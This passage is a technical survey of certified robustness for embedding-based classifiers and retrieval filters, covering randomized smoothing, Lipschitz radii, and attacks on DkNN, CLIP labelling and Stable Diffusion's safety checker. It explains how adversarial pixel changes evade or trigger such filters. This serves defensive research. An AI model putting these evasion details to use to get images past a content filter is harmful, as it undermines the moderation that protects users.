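Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, rebuilt DkNN for MNIST with the original network design and 75 neighbours, and attacked the neighbour search directly. Their version classified 98.83% of unaltered test images correctly. Their attack reduced accuracy to 17.44% with pixel changes of up to 0.2, and to zero with changes of up to 0.3. The older first-layer attack left accuracy at 88.91% at the 0.2 limit. An attack that instead kept the l2 norm of the change small fooled DkNN on every image, with an average norm of 2.16.

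The l-infinity attacks generally spread faint changes over the whole image without noticeably changing which digit it showed. The attacker also did not have to make most neighbours wrong at every layer. In the case Sitawarin and Wagner illustrate, most first-layer neighbours still had the correct label, while almost every last-layer neighbour had the wrong one. The prediction depends on the total count across layers, so wrong labels in the later layers could outnumber the correct ones in the first.

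Rejecting every image with a credibility below 0.1 caught many of these images but lowered accuracy on unaltered digits to 91.15%. It also missed 28% of the successful attacks at 0.2 and 43% of those at 0.3, even though the attack was not designed to raise credibility. When Sitawarin and Wagner allowed the attack l2 changes of about 3.4, the average credibility of its successes rose to 0.38, compared with 0.66 for unaltered images.

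DkNN computes credibility from the embedding's position after any attack has moved it. Agreement among many neighbours shows that the embedding lies deep inside a region, but not how small a change to the image could have moved it there. The calibration set doesn't help, since it contains only ordinary images.

### Neighbours on adversarially trained features

In adversarial training, a network is attacked throughout training and learns to classify the attacked images correctly. In their later paper on defences, Sitawarin and Wagner ran a vote of 75 neighbours on the features of networks trained this way. The table compares each network's own output with the neighbour vote on its features. The norms are the average l2 changes that the attacks needed.

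| Encoder | Network alone: accuracy | Network alone: norm | Lookup: accuracy | Lookup: norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 98.8% | 1.47 | 98.7% | 2.11 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 94.7% | 2.91 | 97.3% | 3.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 93.0% | 0.21 | 93.0% | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 80.5% | 1.24 | 79.5% | 2.30 |

The largest gain is on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, where accuracy under attacks of norm up to 1 also rose, from 49.2% to 63.7%. With ordinary training on the same data, the lookup made results worse. Neighbour search evidently adds little protection of its own when tiny changes to the image can move the features a long way.

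These gains are empirical, and part of the difference may come from the attacks, because Sitawarin and Wagner used one attack on the networks and a different, heuristic one on the lookups. One of their lookups, on MNIST features trained against l-infinity attacks, seemed very robust until they tried a slower attack that uses only the predicted labels. On the first hundred test images, the slower attack succeeded with an average norm of about 2.0, much less than the heuristic attack had needed.

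### Why a large margin gives no input radius

The rule d/(2L) needs a proven Lipschitz bound L, but for most deep encoders the provable bounds are far too large to be useful. Measured values of L can't replace them because they are not proven.

The product of the layers' largest stretches can be much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, even if every factor is exact. For example, let the first layer of a small network map a number x to the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2. A ReLU then replaces negative values with zero, without increasing any distance, and the next layer adds the two values, which can stretch distances by another √2. The product is 2, but the network computes |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The adding layer reaches its full stretch only when both of its inputs change by the same amount, and here one of them is always zero.

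Chaining twenty such blocks still gives |x|, whose true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of the layer constants rises to 2²⁰, or about a million. Using that product as the bound, a margin of 0.6 certifies a radius of about 0.0000003, instead of the 0.3 that the true constant would give. Real networks are less contrived, but the error compounds with depth in the same way.

The other approach is to measure how strongly the encoder stretches small changes near a particular image. This local stretch is the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of the encoder's derivatives at that image. Sitawarin and Wagner found an average norm of 26.2 for their ordinary MNIST encoder and 1.76 for the one trained against l2 attacks. However, 1.76 can't be used as L, because L has to bound the stretch at every point the attacker can reach, and each Jacobian norm measures it at only one point.

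For example, suppose an encoder takes a single number x, and its output is constant up to x = 0.01 and rises with slope 100 after that. Its derivative at x = 0 is zero, which would suggest an unlimited radius, yet moving x from 0 to 0.02 moves the embedding by 1. Taking the largest derivative at many nearby points gives a better estimate, but the steepest point may still lie between the samples, so neither this method nor sampling pairs of inputs can certify a radius.

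The local stretch can mislead even as a rough guide. One of their encoders, a variational autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct images), had an average Jacobian norm of only 2.12. The lookup on its features failed at an average change of 2.09, about the same as for the ordinary encoder, whose norm was 26.2. Robustness also depends on how close together the encoder places images of different classes.

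An uncertified lookup can withstand larger attacks than a certified one. The 1-nearest-neighbour lookup that the same paper certified, on an encoder with a Lipschitz bound of 1, was broken by attacks with an average size of 1.82, while breaking the uncertified lookup on adversarially trained features took an average of 3.04. An operator may reasonably prefer the second system, but can't state a certified radius for it. Randomized smoothing can supply a radius without L, but only for a modified system that averages over noise.

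### An attacker who moves the features directly

*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* assumes that a tiny change to the input can move the embedding arbitrarily far, instead of trying to find L. If the attacker could also choose any direction, every classifier that uses more than one label would fail. The paper therefore restricts movement to a random subspace of fixed dimension through the embedding, such as a line or a plane. The attacker knows the classifier and the subspace, and may move the embedding to any point in that subspace.

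If a classifier must always answer, this attacker has a substantial chance of success on most examples from at least one class, however well separated the classes are.

This follows from a volume argument. In a ball in feature space so large that nearly all the data lie close to its centre, at least one label fills no more than half the volume. A ball of the same size centred on the embedding of an example with that label almost coincides with the first, so a random point in it has a different label with a probability of nearly one half or more. Picking a random point is the same as picking a random direction and then a distance. Since the attacker can choose the distance, the attack succeeds at least that often.

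This argument fails if the classifier can abstain, because it may then abstain on most of the large ball. The paper's thresholded lookup abstains whenever no stored example lies within τ. Its guarantee assumes that τ is small compared with r, the distance from the test embedding to the nearest stored example of another class.

If the subspace is a line, the attacker can succeed only if the line passes within τ of a stored example of another class. For an example at distance r or more, the sine of the angle between the line and the direction of the example must then be at most τ/r. A random line in n dimensions satisfies this with probability at most (τ/r)ⁿ⁻¹, so with N stored examples the attacker's chance is at most N(τ/r)ⁿ⁻¹. For 512 dimensions, 50,000 examples and τ/r = 0.8, this is below 10⁻⁴⁴. The theorem also covers larger subspaces, with an exponent that shrinks as the dimension of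 the subspace grows.

The paper also bounds how often ordinary inputs get no answer, because a lookup that always abstained would be safe but useless. Suppose balls of radius τ/2 cover nearly all of each class, and each ball has enough probability mass for the stored data to include a point from it. Any input in one of these balls then lies within τ of a stored example and receives an answer.

On CIFAR-10, with features trained to cluster by class, a linear classifier had 5.6% error on unaltered images and 100% under attack along random lines. The thresholded lookup with τ = 2.0 had 33.4% error under attack and almost never abstained on unaltered images. In 512 dimensions the bound above is negligible unless r is close to τ or smaller, so these errors must come mainly from images that don't satisfy the separation assumption. Deleting stored examples closer than τ to an example of another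 class reduced the error under attack to 4.8%, and the lookup then abstained on 3.3% of unaltered images.

*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* describes this robustness as certified because the experiments compute the attacker's best move along each line exactly. But the certificate applies to a model of attack in feature space, which the paper calls an abstraction, and gives no radius in pixels. A real attacker uses the network's derivatives to look for a useful direction rather than accepting a random one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and its embedding only 512, so small image changes may well be able to push the embedding in every direction, though more easily in some than in others. The theorem still holds for directions that are not quite uniform. If their distribution is at most κ times as dense as the uniform one, the error bound grows roughly by a factor of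 κ. No finite κ applies if the attacker can choose the direction.

### A radius measured through a forest

Some encoders, such as those built from random forests, have no Lipschitz constant. Each decision tree in a random forest sends an input from its root to a leaf through a series of threshold tests. In *Kernel of Partition Paths*, Mahler (2026) turns a forest into an embedding with one weighted coordinate for each node, which is non-zero only if the input passes through that node. The squared distance between two embeddings then equals a weighted length of the path between the two inputs' leaves in each tree, averaged over the trees.

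Mahler fits a linear score with weight vector w on this embedding. If a correctly classified input's score is m away from zero, its sign cannot change while the embedding moves less than m/‖w‖. The proof is short and involves no probability. Mahler states that this radius applies in the forest's own metric, not to changes in the raw input, and that it certifies the fitted linear model rather than the original forest.

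The distinction matters because the embedding can jump when the input barely changes. If a tree tests whether a temperature exceeds 30 degrees, a change from 29.999 to 30.001 can move the embedding as far as a change from 10 to 50. Making the input change smaller does not shrink the jump, so no finite L exists and d/(2L) cannot give a radius. Finding a radius for the raw input would require examining the tree thresholds, as other researchers do when they verify tree ensembles.

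### Gaussian clusters in a pretrained latent space

In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) present a certificate that can be translated back to the input. (A latent space is another name for a feature space.) They replace the stored examples with one Gaussian distribution per class, fitted to that class's embeddings. A new embedding receives the label whose Gaussian fits it best, judged mainly by a class-specific Mahalanobis distance.

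Let m be the lead of the winning score over the runner-up. Their first certificate guarantees the label for every move of the embedding up to

m / (c + √(c² + hm)).

Here 2c is the fastest rate at which the lead over any rival changes at the current embedding, and h allows for differences in class shape. If all classes have the same shape, h is zero and the radius is m/(2c). This is the half-space formula for learned linear distances, with class centres in place of stored examples.

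This first radius holds in feature space. A second theorem divides it by L, a local Lipschitz constant of the encoder around x, to get an l2 radius in the input. The step is sound, but in the main theorem as printed, L multiplies only the square root and not the whole denominator, and the appendix has an extra eigenvalue factor. With m = 1, c = 1, h = 0 and L = 10, the derivation supports a radius of 0.05, while the printed main theorem would give about 0.09.

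The larger problem is that L is only an estimate. Emmanouilidis and colleagues start from an image encoder that others had trained to resist attacks, add a few trainable layers, and estimate L with CLEVER, which samples derivatives near x and extrapolates to the largest. The result may be close to the true constant, but it is not a proven upper bound, so their reported input radii are also estimates. On CIFAR-10, they report 90.1% accuracy on unaltered images and "certified" accuracy of 78.2% at an l2 radius of 0.5, against 60.2% for the best smoothed classifier in their comparison. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs with 1,000 classes, they report 45.7% at radius 1, against 67.0% for the best smoothing method. These figures are not equivalent to the smoothing figures, which come with a proof that holds at a stated confidence level.

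Their synthetic tests avoid the problem because the inputs come from Gaussian mixtures and there is no encoder. The first certificate therefore applies directly to the input, and certified accuracy came close to accuracy under attack.

The classifier's feature-space radius at a given point holds whether or not the data are Gaussian, because the fitted classifier is a fixed function of the embedding. The Gaussian assumption matters for predicting how many inputs will receive a certificate. If the true distribution of embeddings differs from the fitted mixture by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch) of at most ε, certified accuracy is at most √(ε/2) lower than it would be under the mixture. A divergence of 0.02 allows a drop of up to 10 percentage points, and a divergence of 2 allows a drop of 100, so the bound then guarantees nothing. Emmanouilidis and colleagues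 report that the embeddings of every class passed a statistical test of normality, but passing such a test puts no upper limit on ε.

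## RetrievalGuard: averaging an image encoder over noise

RetrievalGuard, Wu and colleagues' image-search method based on randomized smoothing, averages an encoder's embeddings over noisy copies of the input. The average has a Lipschitz bound even if the encoder does not, so a margin between averaged embeddings gives a radius in pixel space.

### How far the average can move

Let h be the original encoder, and suppose that none of its embeddings is longer than F. If the encoder divides every embedding by its length, F is 1. The smoothed encoder is

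g(x) = E[h(x + z)],

where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value, and E is the average over that noise.

Suppose a second image y is at l2 distance r from x. Then g(x) and g(y) average the same function h over two different clouds of noisy images, one centred on x and the other on y. Where the clouds overlap, they contribute the same embeddings to both averages. These cancel in the difference g(x) − g(y), so only the parts that do not overlap can make the averages differ.

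The cloud around x is denser than the cloud around y everywhere on x's side of the plane midway between them. That plane is r/2 away from x, or r/(2σ) standard deviations. A share Φ(r/(2σ)) of x's cloud lies on x's side, where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. The share of y's cloud on that side is 1 − Φ(r/(2σ)). The unmatched part of x's cloud is the difference, 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1, and y's cloud has an equal unmatched part on the other side.

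In the worst case, h sends one unmatched part to a vector of length F and the other to the opposite vector, which is 2F away. Hence

‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ 2F[2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1].

With F = 1, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.16.

Wu and colleagues show that no smaller bound holds for every encoder. Their example is an encoder h that takes a single number and returns F if it is positive and −F if it is negative. Because h jumps at zero, it has no Lipschitz constant, but its average g rises smoothly, and the difference between g(x) and g(−x) equals the bound exactly.

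The bound is steepest at r = 0, where its slope of F√(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80F/σ, is a Lipschitz constant for g. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, note that earlier work had established a Lipschitz bound for averages of bounded vector functions. RetrievalGuard applies the idea to a nearest-neighbour search and works out the radius and the sampling error.

### The radius and its ceiling

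Let d be the feature-space margin measured with g. By the half-margin lemma, the label survives as long as g(x) moves less than d/2. It is therefore enough that

2F[2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1] < d/2,

and solving for r gives the certified radius

**r = 2σ · Φ⁻¹(1/2 + d/(8F)).**

The same steps work for a filter that blocks everything within a threshold distance of a listed item. The embedding may then move by the full threshold slack s, so the radius is 2σ · Φ⁻¹(1/2 + s/(4F)).

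The margin d is at most 2F. By the triangle inequality, it can't exceed the distance between the nearest item of the winning label and any item of another label, and two vectors of length at most F are at most 2F apart. Setting d = 2F gives r = 2σ · Φ⁻¹(3/4), or about 1.35σ, which is the largest radius this formula can certify, however well the encoder separates its classes.

Wu and colleagues prefer this formula to the simpler d/(2L) because the straight-line bound becomes much too large when x and y are far apart. But the two give similar results within the range that the formula can certify. With L = 0.80F/σ, the simpler rule gives about 0.63σd/F, which at the largest possible margin is 1.25σ, compared with 1.35σ from the formula. For ordinary margins the difference is negligible.

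Increasing σ raises the ceiling but tends to reduce d. Strong noise hides the content of an image, so the embeddings of its noisy copies point in different directions and partly cancel in the average. If half the copies map to one unit vector and half to another at right angles to it, the average has length 0.71. Averaged embeddings of different images can also end up closer together. The best σ depends on how well the original encoder works on noisy images.

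### Estimating the average

Computing g exactly is not possible for a deep network, so RetrievalGuard estimates it by averaging the embeddings of n noisy copies of each image. It then subtracts an allowance for estimation error from the margin it measures.

Wu and colleagues use a concentration inequality, which limits how often a sample average strays from the true one. For embeddings with k coordinates, the probability that the estimate is off by more than ε is at most (k + 1) · exp(−3ε²n/(8F²)). Each of the two distances in the margin compares two estimated embeddings, so each may be off by 2ε, and the margin by 4ε. If the whole calculation may fail with probability α, the amount to subtract is

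4√(8F² · ln(4(k + 1)/α) / (3n)).

For F = 1, k = 128, α = 0.01 and n = 100,000, this is about 0.068. The table shows the effect of other sample sizes for an image with an estimated margin of 0.4, with σ = 0.5.

| Noisy copies | Amount subtracted | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.680 | none |
| 10,000 | 0.215 | 0.058 |
| 100,000 | 0.068 | 0.104 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.022 | 0.119 |
| exact average | 0 | 0.126 |

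The allowance shrinks only with the square root of n, so reducing it by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many copies. The dimension of the embedding matters much less, because it appears inside a logarithm. Going from 128 to 512 coordinates raises the allowance from 0.068 to about 0.072.

The proof has a small gap. It splits α over four embeddings, one of which is the winning label's stored item that looked nearest in the sample. Which item looks nearest depends partly on the noise, so the error bound should cover every item that might have been picked. With five stored items of the winning label, this would raise the allowance from 0.068 to about 0.070, so the published radii would barely change.

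The 1% failure probability applies to each image separately, so up to ten false certificates across a thousand certified images would be consistent with the guarantee.

### Product photographs

The main experiment used Online-Products, a collection of 120,053 photographs of items for sale. Wu and colleagues trained the encoder on 11,318 classes of product and tested it on 1,000 classes not used in training. The encoder was a ResNet50, a common 50-layer image network, already trained on ImageNet. Further training moved embeddings of the same product closer together and embeddings of different products further apart. The resulting encoder produced 128-dimensional embeddings of length 1.

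RetrievalGuard trains one encoder on clean photographs and another on photographs with Gaussian noise, then smooths both with σ = 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. For each radius r, it counts the queries whose nearest stored item has the right class and whose certified radius exceeds r. Apart from sampling error, this count gives a proven lower bound on astuteness.

The encoder trained on noise did better at every σ because the noise is large. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical l2 norm of about 194. An encoder trained only on clean photographs has not been trained on anything like the noisy images used in smoothing, so its embeddings of them are poor and averaging them still gives a poor embedding.

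With low noise, many queries were certified at small radii but none at large radii. Raising the noise level σ allowed larger radii to be certified, but fewer queries were correct at small radii. An operator therefore has to choose σ based on the size of the attacks that matter most.

The sampling allowance also leaves some correct retrievals without a certificate, because their estimated margins are smaller than the allowance. With the noise-trained encoder at σ = 1, this happened to about 14% of correct retrievals at n = 10,000 and about 4% at n = 100,000. Increasing n to a million copies improved the results only slightly.

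These rejection rates also give a rough idea of the margins. If 14% of correct retrievals had an estimated margin below 0.215, the other 86% had an estimated margin of at least that. Subtracting 0.068 leaves 0.147, which gives a radius of 0.09 at σ = 1. So most correct retrievals probably had a radius of at least 0.09 at the larger sample size, though this is approximate because estimates from fewer copies are noisier.

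A radius of 0.10 on images of this size covers a one-level change in about 700 of the 150,528 values. Changing every value by one level has an l2 norm of 1.52. Nobody would see that change, but no certificate in the experiment can cover it, because the ceiling is 1.35 at σ = 1, the strongest noise tested. The certificates aren't vacuous, because attackers who optimise for a small l2 norm can succeed with very small changes. Sitawarin and Wagner broke an ordinary lookup on CIFAR-10 with changes that averaged 0.14, although CIFAR-10 images are far smaller.

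Evaluating one image with 100,000 copies took about three minutes on an Nvidia Tesla P40 graphics card. At that speed, a million uploads would occupy one card for 5.7 years. Faster hardware or a smaller n would reduce that time.

### Which system the guarantee covers

As with any smoothed system, the certificate covers only the smoothed encoder g. Wu and colleagues stress that the original encoder h has no robustness guarantee, and they report results only for smoothed models.

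RetrievalGuard also uses g to embed its gallery, the collection of images it searches. The margin d is measured among those averaged embeddings. If the operator replaces the gallery embeddings with ones from h, or adds an item, the margin may change and the operator has to recompute the certificate.

The half-margin lemma holds however the stored vectors were produced, provided that they stay fixed. An operator could compute each gallery image's averaged embedding once, save it, and treat the saved vectors as exact reference points. Only the query's embedding is then uncertain, so by the same concentration inequality, the allowance for 100,000 copies falls from 0.068 to about 0.032.

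A deployed filter must also estimate the average for an attacked image. The theorem guarantees that the exact g keeps the label everywhere inside the radius, but near the edge its margin may be close to zero, so an estimate from finitely many noisy copies could pick the wrong neighbour. RetrievalGuard's test would not certify such an image, and the filter could send it to a human reviewer as a precaution.

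*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) points out that smoothing certifies robustness in the vector space where the noise is added. For audio, noise can be added to the raw waveform or to features computed from it, and the resulting radii apply to different objects. Likewise, adding noise to h(x) would certify robustness only to changes in the embedding. Even when the noise is added to pixels, if the filter first shrinks and crops an upload, the radius applies to the cropped image. Converting it into a radius for the uploaded file requires a bound on how much the resizing step can enlarge a change.

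### Class prototypes instead of a gallery

*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) applies the same averaging to a lookup that stores one vector per class. This vector, the class's prototype, is the mean embedding of its examples. *Few-shot learning* means recognising classes from only a few labelled examples, as a moderator must do with five examples of a new kind of prohibited image.

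RetrievalGuard's first theorem states that if every embedding has length 1, the average g has Lipschitz constant √(2/π)/σ, the same slope as before. The proof differentiates g along a unit direction v. The derivative is the average of h(x + z) times the component of z along v, divided by σ². Since h has length 1, the derivative's length is at most the average absolute value of that component divided by σ², and that average is σ√(2/π). The bound doesn't depend on the number of pixels because it involves only one component of the noise.

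The second theorem replaces half the margin with the distance from g(x) to the plane midway between the two closest prototypes c₁ and c₂:

γ = (‖g(x) − c₂‖² − ‖g(x) − c₁‖²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖).

This is the half-space formula from lookups under a linear distance, applied in feature space. The certified radius is γ divided by the Lipschitz constant, or about 1.25σγ. If σ = 1 and the two prototypes are 1.0 apart and lie 0.4 and 0.8 from g(x), then γ = 0.24 and the radius is 0.30. RetrievalGuard's formula gives 0.25 for the same distances.

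One printing of the theorem squares the distance between prototypes in the denominator. Its proof does not support the square, and the conference version of Pautov and colleagues' paper omits it. The squared formula gives too large a radius when the prototypes are less than 1 apart.

A more serious problem is that the formula uses only the two closest prototypes, and the nearest boundary may belong to a third. For example, if g(x) is at 0 on a line with prototypes at 0.5, 0.6 and −0.65, the two closest are 0.5 and 0.6, and the boundary between them is at 0.55. But the boundary between 0.5 and −0.65 is at −0.075, so a move of 0.075 can change the label, even though the theorem guarantees a radius of 0.55. Computing γ for every rival prototype and taking the smallest fixes this. RetrievalGuard doesn't need this correction because the half-margin lemma covers every stored item.

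Pautov and colleagues build their prototypes with the plain encoder and smooth only the query. This is sound because the prototypes are fixed, and it also keeps sampling error out of them.

Random error makes the squared distance from a sample average to a prototype larger, on average, than the true squared distance from g(x). The procedure therefore draws two independent batches of noisy copies, subtracts the prototype from each batch's average, and takes the dot product of the results, whose expected value is exactly the squared distance. It keeps drawing copies until confidence intervals separate the closest prototype from the rest, or stops without an answer after 500,000. With five classes and α = 0.001, the reported chance of a false certificate is about 0.6%. That figure treats the procedure as a single test, although it checks the intervals repeatedly and may stop when random error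 happens to separate them.

They tested a small network with four convolutional layers and 512-number embeddings on photographs of birds and on few-shot versions of CIFAR and ImageNet, using 500 test images from each set. The procedure could not identify a closest prototype for 1.2% to 3.8% of images, and most of the others needed fewer than 10,000 copies. On a Tesla V100 card, certification averaged 0.04 seconds per image when it started from 1,000 copies and 4.7 seconds when it started from 100,000. Much of the difference from RetrievalGuard's three minutes presumably comes from the smaller network and the newer card.

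An attack that took one step along the averaged gradient did little harm to the smoothed lookup. A 20-step version did more harm, especially with larger changes to the input, but the lookup still performed well. Accuracy under both attacks was higher than certified accuracy.

### Certificates without the ceiling

The ceiling of 1.35σ comes from the proof, not from a weakness of smoothed encoders. For d to reach 2F, the averaged embedding g(x) must have length F. Since no embedding is longer than F, the average can be that long only if h gives the same embedding for almost every noisy copy of the image. Then g is constant and the true radius is infinite, yet the formula certifies only 1.35σ. The bound on g allows for the worst encoder whose embeddings have length at most F, and it doesn't use this encoder's embeddings of the noisy copies.

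Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, use more of that information. Their system identifies a speaker by comparing the embedding of a recording with one stored vector of length 1 for each enrolled person. Let u be the unit vector that points from the second-closest stored vector towards the closest. For each noisy copy, they project the embedding on u and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1. The average of these numbers is

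φ = 1/2 + ½⟨g(x), u⟩,

where the angle brackets denote the dot product. It exceeds 1/2 exactly when g(x) is closer to the first stored vector than to the second. Standard smoothing theory then gives a radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(φ), which has the same form as the one that *Double Down on Defense* (2026) gives for a yes-or-no match. It grows without limit as φ approaches 1.

The gain depends on how far g(x) lies along u. At a projection of 0.1, the new radius and that of Pautov and colleagues are both about 0.125σ. At 0.5, the new radius is 0.67σ and theirs is 0.63σ, and at 0.9 the new radius is 1.64σ and theirs is 1.13σ. The new radius is therefore much larger only for inputs whose noisy copies agree strongly. Korzh and colleagues describe the improvement in their tests as marginal, and they compared against the formula with the squared denominator, so the size of the improvement is also uncertain.

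Their certified radii are small. With the default σ of 0.01, they plot certified accuracy only up to an l2 norm of about 0.004 to 0.006, and most of the tests use three-second recordings. The smoothed system withstood much larger changes in the attacks they tried, though they caution that stronger attacks exist. Their theorem also considers only the two closest stored vectors, so it has the same problem with a third prototype.

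With K enrolled speakers, the stated error probability is 1 − (1 − α)^(K+1), which comes to 67% for the default values of α = 0.001 and K = 1,118. The real error rate is probably far lower, since the formula adds up worst cases, but the proof guarantees only that it is no higher than 67%. Setting α to one in a million would reduce this bound to about 0.1% and widen the confidence intervals by less than 40%. A filter with thousands of stored items has the same problem if it estimates the distance to each one separately.

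Kumar and Goldstein's *center smoothing* replaces the average with the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. A few extreme outputs can shift an average far but don't move this ball, so the method needs no limit F on the length of an embedding.

To certify an input change of size r, the method finds a larger ball around that centre, containing enough of the noisy outputs that more than half would still fall inside after any change of that size. Two balls that each hold more than half of the outputs must share a point, so by the triangle inequality their centres can't be far apart. With the approximations that make the calculation practical, the output moves by at most three times the radius of the larger ball.

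With the half-margin lemma, this certifies a lookup whenever three times that radius is less than d/2. For σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the larger ball must hold about 87% of the noisy embeddings. If its radius is 0.09, the output moves by at most 0.27, so any lookup with a margin above 0.54 is certified. For a margin of 0.6 at the same σ, RetrievalGuard's formula certifies only r = 0.19. The advantage disappears when the noisy embeddings are widely scattered, because the ball is then too large. Kumar and Goldstein tested their method on face detection, image generation and image reconstruction, not on nearest-neighbour search, and needed one to three minutes per example.

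## Matching images to text labels with CLIP-type encoders

An operator who has no example pictures of something can still describe it in words. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text. Training on pictures and captions from the internet raises the dot product between the embeddings of a picture and its caption, and lowers it for mismatched pairs. To label a picture, the operator writes a prompt for each label, such as "a picture of a ship", and picks the prompt whose embedding has the largest dot product with the picture's. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (Nirala, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) describes this procedure. If every embedding has length 1, the dot product is the cosine, and the procedure is a 1-nearest-neighbour lookup with one stored vector per label.

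Small pixel changes can defeat CLIP's matching of images to text labels. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 1/255 reduced a large CLIP model's accuracy from 83.7% to 4.0% on general image datasets. On fine-grained datasets, whose categories resemble each other more, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 0.3%.

### A filter built from concept vectors

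Stable Diffusion, an image generator, comes with a filter of this type. The code of Hugging Face's *safety checker* (2023) computes the CLIP embedding of a generated picture and its cosine with each of 17 stored concept vectors. The filter flags the picture if any cosine exceeds its concept's own threshold. If the picture's cosine with any of three further "special care" vectors exceeds that vector's threshold, the code makes the filter stricter by adding 0.01 to all 17 concept cosines. One version of the code replaces flagged pictures with black ones.

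In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert explains that the developers set the thresholds by hand and hid the names of the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. But the vectors and thresholds are among the model's parameters, so anyone who downloads the model can compute the scores. An attacker doesn't need the concepts' names to lower the scores.

The filter blocks a picture if any of its 17 scores crosses the threshold for that concept. A certificate against evasion, where an attacker tries to get a flagged picture through, therefore only has to show that one score stays above its threshold. A certificate against collision, where a harmless picture gets blocked, has to show that all 17 stay below. The collision certificate should also use thresholds lowered by 0.01, in case the attack triggers a special-care vector.

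### Votes with changing prompts

Randomized smoothing can certify a CLIP labeller by a vote over noisy copies of the image, but changing the prompts creates a new classifier, which needs a new certificate. Nirala and colleagues avoid most of the repeated work by storing the embeddings of the noisy copies, which don't depend on the prompts. For each new set of prompts, they compute only the dot products and the vote. On ImageNet, this made certification 46 times faster.

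Replacing the stored embeddings with a fitted normal distribution saves storage and raises the speed-up to 137-fold. However, Nirala and colleagues describe this version as heuristic, and its radius sometimes exceeded the certified one.

### A bound on the cosine

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) certifies the embedding itself, which doesn't require choosing the labels first. As in RetrievalGuard, the smoothed encoder f̂ averages the embeddings of noisy copies of the input, but the guarantee concerns an angle instead of a Euclidean distance.

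For an ordinary encoder f whose embeddings have length 1, the *Gaussian robustness score* of an image x is

S = ½(1 + E[cos(f(x + z), f(x))]),

where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the noise never moves the embedding, S is 1. If the noisy embeddings are on average at right angles to the clean one, S is ½. For every attacked image x′ within l2 distance ε of x, the theorem states that

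**cos(f̂(x′), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1,**

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) is larger than ε/σ. With S = 0.94, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the cosine is at least 0.71.

To prove the bound, we fix the clean image x and give every image t the score ½(1 + cos(f(t), f(x))), which lies between 0 and 1. By standard smoothing theory, Φ⁻¹ of the Gaussian average of any such score changes by at most ε/σ when the centre of the noise moves by ε. The average is S at x, so it is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) at x′. The average at x′ also equals ½(1 + ⟨f̂(x′), f(x)⟩), so the dot product is at least the right-hand side of the bound. Since f̂(x′) is an average of unit vectors, its length is at most 1, and dividing a positive dot product by that length to get the cosine cannot decrease it.

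The comparison uses the smoothed encoder for the attacked image and the ordinary encoder for the clean image, whereas RetrievalGuard uses a smoothed encoder for both. The certificate therefore protects the label that the ordinary encoder gives to the clean image.

This comparison also makes the bound start at 2S − 1 with no attack, or 0.88 for S = 0.94, because the noise alone might have turned the average away from f(x), though often it won't have. For example, if half the noisy embeddings lie 28 degrees to one side of f(x) and half lie 28 degrees to the other, their average points exactly at f(x), so the true cosine is 1 but the bound is still 0.88.

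### Scores with and without denoising

Xia and colleagues define a feature radius as the largest ε for which the bound guarantees a cosine of at least 0.5. Solving for ε gives σ[Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)].

Encoders trained without noise have low scores. Xia and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged and add two small networks. A denoiser with about ten million parameters reduces the noise in the image before encoding, and a mapper corrects the embedding afterwards. The theorem still applies because its proof does not depend on how the system turns a noisy image into a unit vector.

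The table gives results at σ = 0.5 for CLIP and two related encoders, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP. The last two columns show the share of images with a feature radius of at least 0.25 or 0.5 when the added networks are used.

| Encoder | Average radius, encoder alone | Average radius, with denoiser and mapper | Share at 0.25 | Share at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 94.3% | 37.2% |
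| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 98.1% | 56.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 74.0% | 22.0% |

Without the added networks, no image reached 0.5. The networks were trained on 5,000 ImageNet photographs from 50 classes and tested on 2,500 from the same classes. A moderation filter receives much more varied pictures, and the denoiser may work less well on them.

### The critical cosine between two labels

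Two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.5 can get different labels. How far an embedding can rotate before its label changes depends on where the text labels' embeddings lie.

Let z = f(x) be the clean embedding, t_y the text embedding of the winning label and t_k that of a rival, all of length 1. The scores are a_y = z · t_y and a_k = z · t_k, and ρ = t_y · t_k is the cosine between the two texts. The labels tie on the plane of vectors at right angles to t_y − t_k. Its distance from z is

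h = (a_y − a_k)/‖t_y − t_k‖ = (a_y − a_k)/√(2(1 − ρ)).

This is the half-space formula for a linear distance again, applied to unit vectors. To find the unit vector on the plane that is closest to z in angle, project z onto the plane and rescale the result to length 1. By Pythagoras, the projection has length √(1 − h²), which is also the cosine between z and that closest vector. The *critical cosine* is therefore

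**γ = √(1 − (a_y − a_k)²/(2(1 − ρ))).**

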